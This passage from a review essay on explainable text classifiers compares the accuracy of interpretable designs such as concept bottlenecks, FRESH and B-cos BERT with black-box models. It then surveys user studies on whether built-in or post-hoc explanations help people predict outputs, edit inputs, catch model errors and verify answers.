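None of these comparisons includes the leading language models of late 2026, which may well do better. On bug severity, though, the labels limit how accurate any model can be. Kanatov and colleagues cite earlier research that found inconsistent ratings for about half of the duplicate reports in three software projects.

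### What the explainable designs lose

Most of the self-explaining classifiers from the previous two sections contain a neural network, so they may lose less accuracy than word-count models do. The next table compares each with a less restricted model on the same task. Scores are accuracy or F1 out of 100. The rows use different data and reference models, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

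| Design | Source | Task | Less restricted model | Explainable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | Scherp and colleagues | News, 8 topics | 98.3 | 97.5 | 0.8 |
| Word weights | Scherp and colleagues | Film-review sentences | 90.0 | 76.4 | 13.6 |
| Selector and predictor trained together | Jain and colleagues | Film-review sentences | 90 | 74 | 16 |
| FRESH | Jain and colleagues | Film-review sentences | 90 | 81 | 9 |
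| FRESH | Jain and colleagues | Film reviews | 95 | 94 | 1 |
| Diversity LSTM | Mohankumar and colleagues | Film reviews | 89.5 | 88.5 | 1 |
| B-cos BERT | Wang and colleagues | Film reviews | 94.1 | 89.9 | 4.2 |
| Text Bottleneck Model | Ludan and colleagues | Three sentiment tasks | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.4 |
| Text Bottleneck Model | Ludan and colleagues | Six other tasks | 82.3 | 74.5 | 7.8 |
| Rulebook applied by a language model | Zhou and colleagues | Return to hospital | 65.2 | 59.7 | 5.5 |

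Sun and colleagues' smaller concept bottleneck stayed within 0.6 points of RoBERTa on all four of its datasets, though leaked labels may partly explain this. Task-scaling hardly changed F1, and wrapper boxes mostly matched the networks they replaced. Backpacks have no classification results to compare, and the tests of Steerling-8B can't isolate the concept layer's effect on accuracy.

The concept bottlenecks are the most interesting case for Rudin's premise, which concerns data with meaningful features. They turn a text into a short table of such features, and a weighted sum of these then does almost as well as a black box on sentiment. The hard step is now filling in the table, which a network does. Accuracy fell where GPT-4 measured the concepts badly, as with fake news.

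Word weights explain the whole computation but lose the most accuracy on sentiment. Accuracy hardly drops with a concept bottleneck, which explains only the last step. The jointly trained selector doesn't fit this pattern, since it explains little and loses 16 points, probably because it is so hard to train.

### The other costs

A model that is explainable by design takes work before it makes its first decision. B-cos networks need altered layers and new training, FRESH trains two classifiers, and Steerling-8B needed concept labels for about 11 billion passages. A company that rents its classifier can't do any of this work.

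Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of language model queries by storing which rules apply to which validation texts. They can then score any combination of rules without querying the model again. With 40 candidate rules and 200 texts, 8,000 queries are enough to score any of the roughly one trillion possible combinations.

LIME and SHAP need no retraining, but every explanation takes extra computation. A platform might classify a million comments a day and explain 10,000 of them on appeal. At LIME's default of 5,000 variants per text, the explanations would take 50 million runs of the classifier, 50 times as many as the decisions. Zschache and Hartwig found that energy use closely follows running time, so the electricity bill would grow in much the same way. A B-cos explanation is much quicker to compute. The contributions in a word-adding classifier need no extra computation, because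 the program has already calculated them.

### When does the gap matter?

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. When Scherp and colleagues trained BERT five times on each task, the standard deviation of its accuracy was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, two training runs can easily differ by 0.4 points by chance. The Text Bottleneck Model loses no more than that in accuracy on sentiment.

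Settings affect accuracy more than chance does. Lowering BERT's learning rate, the size of its training adjustments, from 0.00005 to 0.000035 raised its accuracy on the medical abstracts from 71.5% to 73.5%. Published results for the same BERT model on those abstracts range from 60.5% to 73.5%, and the SVM's 67.4% falls inside that range. One paper reported 76.1% for BERT on film-review sentences, slightly below the SVM. Scherp and colleagues suspect that poor settings caused the low score. Without that paper, the SVM still falls within BERT's published range on three of the five tasks, but not on the film-review sentences. A company's claim that its black box is two points better than an interpretable model therefore means little unless somebody has tuned both with equal care.

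A gap of 13.6 points, by contrast, would mean 136,000 additional mistakes on a million texts, and no plausible amount of tuning would close it. Even a small gap can matter if the mistakes fall on the cases people care about most. A classifier of medical notes could have a good average score and still be dangerous if it misread "no sign of infection".

The model with the best average score can also be the wrong choice. In the bug-report study, the fine-tuned Llama 3 had the best macro-F1 but found only 36% of the critical bugs. Qwen 2.5 scored lower than the best TF-IDF classifier but found 69% of them, though it recognised only 21% of the minor ones. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing critical bugs could reasonably prefer Qwen.

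## Do people judge and decide better with built-in explanations?

The accuracy figures so far are for classifiers working alone. But in moderation, hiring and medicine, a person often makes the final decision, and good explanations could make up for a less accurate model. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and the person using it corrects a third of its mistakes without adding any. Together they are right 93.3% of the time, slightly more often than a 93% accurate classifier working alone.

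Researchers have tested whether built-in explanations help people predict what the model will do (its simulatability), notice when it is wrong, and make better decisions with it than they would alone. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Someone who knows which words a fake-review detector associates with fakes may predict its labels well without knowing whether a review is fake. Someone who copies the labels of a very accurate detector will decide well without noticing its mistakes.

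### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave 32 students two kinds of prediction test. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so students couldn't do well by guessing the true label.

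Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of a model's outputs on sentences from film reviews. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of almost 10 points. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 points, a clear improvement, when the model predicted income from a table of personal data.

One of the five methods was a built-in explanation, from a neural network that labels a text by finding the most similar of 40 stored prototypes for each label and shows the user the closest one. In the counterfactual tests, with text and tables combined, it raised accuracy by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). In the forward tests, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. The gain is weak evidence too, because it is the only significant result among ten comparisons. Even if no method worked, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below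 0.05 about 40% of the time.

In the forward test, Hase and Bansal took the explanations away before the students made their predictions, because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME's output, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test in which people could still see how much each concept contributed to the classifier's label while they predicted it. A high score may therefore show only that people can read those contributions.

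Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants because studies with people are hard to run at scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can do the task without using the explanation, since they can often guess how a classifier will label a film review just by reading the review.

### Changing the model's output

Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explanations. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues therefore mixed the test examples in with the training examples and let people experiment with the model. The 173 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk with about 25 for each version of the study, worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People label only about 60% of such reviews correctly, while a linear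 model that adds up word weights got 87.8% right and a BERT model got 89.8%.

For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's label. They then had three minutes to edit the text to make the classifier less confident in that label, and could watch its output change as they typed. The edited review had to describe the same experience at the hotel, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but couldn't invent a complaint about rude staff. Most groups saw highlighted words in the 20 training reviews. No group saw them in the 10 test reviews, so the test measured what people had learned.

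The linear model's highlights showed its actual word weights. For BERT, participants saw one of four post-hoc explanations. Two were LIME and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual text. The other two came from a linear "student" model trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews. One group saw only the student's word weights as highlights, while another also saw a list of the 20 words that the student associated most strongly with each label.

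| Classifier | Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly (%) | Fall in confidence, training (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Student's word weights | 60.5 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
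| BERT | Student's word weights and word list | 55.7 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly helped people guess the label, even for the linear model. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so the average participant saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts. Their guesses were still only slightly better than chance.

Results were better for editing, where showing people the linear model's weights led to an estimated gain of 13.8 points over the group without explanations (95% interval 7.6 to 19.9). In the test phase, when the weights were no longer visible, the gain shrank to 2.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this significant at the 5% level in their text, but their table marks it only at the 10% level, and the interval of −0.2 to 6.0 includes zero.

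LIME didn't help in either phase, although people followed it. In 67% of cases, the first word they replaced in a review was among the 20% of words that LIME highlighted most. But those edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student model.

The student with the word list had by far the largest effect in the test phase, 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9). People in this group reversed BERT's label in 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% without explanations. So the most useful explanation in the study was post-hoc, from a surrogate that matched BERT's label only 88.2% of the time.

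The list of 40 words probably worked because it was global, applying to every review, whereas a highlight applies to only one. The linear model could have provided an exact list of this kind, but Arora and colleagues didn't test that. Their results therefore favour global explanations over local ones but don't show whether built-in explanations are better than post-hoc ones. The groups were also small, and the study covered only one task. Being able to lower a detector's confidence would also help someone write fake reviews, and it doesn't make anyone better at judging whether a review is fake.

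### Noticing when the model is wrong

The largest experiments on this question used apartment prices, but the model was a weighted sum, like the simplest text classifiers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Both versions of the model predicted the same price in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

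People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed their model no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its weights followed theirs, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

Seeing the weights also made it harder for people to catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to that price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

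Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. When they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better in an experiment where they had to estimate every price before seeing the model. A platform could try both remedies by asking moderators for their own opinion first and flagging comments unlike those in the training data.

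A newer study, of phishing emails, is more encouraging. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a concept bottleneck with six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". They gave each of 363 people ten emails, two of which the model had misclassified:

| Support | Emails classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
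| Label only | 81% |
| Label and concepts | 83% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% |

The three groups with support didn't differ significantly in their overall scores. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the label and fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This difference barely shows in the overall scores because the model got only a fifth of the emails wrong, so 13 points on those emails come to 2.6 points overall.

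Being able to change the concepts didn't help. People mostly changed concepts that the model had got wrong, but they were right 82% of the time when they made a change and 83% when they didn't. Over a third never changed any. In a second study, on photographs of sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't, perhaps because it is easier to agree on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email creates time pressure. Experts may also disregard the model whatever explanation they are given. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts used the concepts to learn how the model behaved but reported giving its predictions little weight.

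An explanation can also improve decisions without helping anyone notice mistakes. If a model is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a person who accepts its advice in a random 70% of cases will be right 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). Accepting it in 80% of cases raises this to 65%. This seems to have happened in an experiment with a 75% accurate AI, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). The share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% with explanations and more detailed advice. But people were only more willing to follow the AI, and no better at telling when it was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), where the predictions were based on tabular data, written explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not make them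 significantly more accurate.

### Can the person check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such mixed results arise because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the answer in seconds without solving the maze. Even a poor AI is useful when its answers can be checked this way. If a person is right 50% of the time, the AI is right 10% of the time, and the person can recognise every correct answer, the two together are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time.

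Word highlights sometimes let a person check whether a model's answer is right. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise can't confirm that a film review is positive, though, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. An explanation can still expose an absurd reason, but Fok and Weld point out that models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and then the person may reject a correct answer.

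Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies and asked whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did no better in 21 tasks, including a toxicity task with highlighted words. It did better in three others, but also did so without explanations. The remaining five were clear successes, and Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in all of them.

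Fok and Weld consider faithfulness, the main advantage of built-in explanations, largely irrelevant to a single decision, because even a false account of the AI's reasoning helps if it points to proof of the answer. A faithful list of word weights shows why a classifier labelled a comment toxic, but the moderator still has to decide whether it is. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a model.

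Recent fact-checking studies mostly support built-in explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a document. People did about as well with a tool that retrieved relevant passages as with the full document, and they were faster. They were also fast with a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer, but they trusted the AI too much and made more mistakes.

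In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict, and two of the three groups also got a written explanation. On average, people used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation (55% and 57% in the two groups) than when they didn't (83%). Since every group had the documents, the study can't show how much the documents helped.

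Other results fit less well. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment on detecting deceptive texts, in which all three kinds of explanation reliably made people more accurate. Fok and Weld's review includes two studies of fake reviews where people shown highlighted words did not outperform the AI. These findings are compatible, because people who are bad at a task can become more accurate by trusting a better model more. They can do this without verifying the model's answers, though they may need to verify them to outperform the model.

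It is also hard to say in advance which explanations allow verification. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), heat maps on images cut factory experts' median error rate to a fifth of the rate with a black-box AI. Fok and Weld list such maps among the explanations that don't allow verification, but an inspector can presumably check a marked spot for a defect. If researchers wait for the results before deciding which explanations are verifiable, no result can count against the theory.

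The phishing study suggests one way for built-in explanations to partly meet Fok and Weld's condition. A reader can check whether an email asks for a reply, and if the model got that wrong, she has a reason to doubt its label. She still can't verify from a list of concepts that the email is fraudulent, since a real manager may also demand a quick reply. Word weights are harder to use because she can't check them against the email at all. Nothing in the text shows whether "invoice" deserves a weight of 0.4.

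### What people say and what they do

Wang and colleagues, who built the B-cos version of BERT, had five students rate explanations of 50 short texts, half from a hate speech task and half from news, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each text, the students compared the B-cos explanation with three post-hoc explanations of ordinary BERT. The students rated the B-cos explanations as significantly easier to understand and closer to human reasoning.

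The raters didn't have to predict an output or catch a mistake, so these ratings measure preference. The scale also favoured B-cos, because its definition of a perfect score for interpretability included "highlighting only the most relevant words", and B-cos models tend to give most words an attribution near zero. The rating for closeness to human reasoning measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

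In other studies, people's preferences predicted their behaviour poorly. Students in Hase and Bansal's study gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on text, 4.78 out of 7, although it hardly improved their predictions. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-fact model with visible weights than in the eight-fact black box, but they followed both equally closely. Warren and colleagues' participants rated written explanations 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.3 for a bare restatement of the verdict, but relied on the AI to the same extent.

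Built-in explanations have changed what people do in a few cases. The linear model's weights helped people edit reviews while the weights were on screen, the prototypes may have helped students predict the effect of a change, and the concepts helped people resist wrong labels on phishing emails. But each was compared with no explanation, so these results don't show an advantage over post-hoc methods. In the counterfactual tests, LIME's gain of 5.3 points was too uncertain to distinguish from the prototypes' 9.5. So far, the only direct evidence here favoring built-in explanations over post-hoc ones is that five students preferred them.

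A fairer experiment would use one concept bottleneck model, show some people its concepts and others LIME explanations of the same decisions, and count how many of the model's mistakes each group caught.
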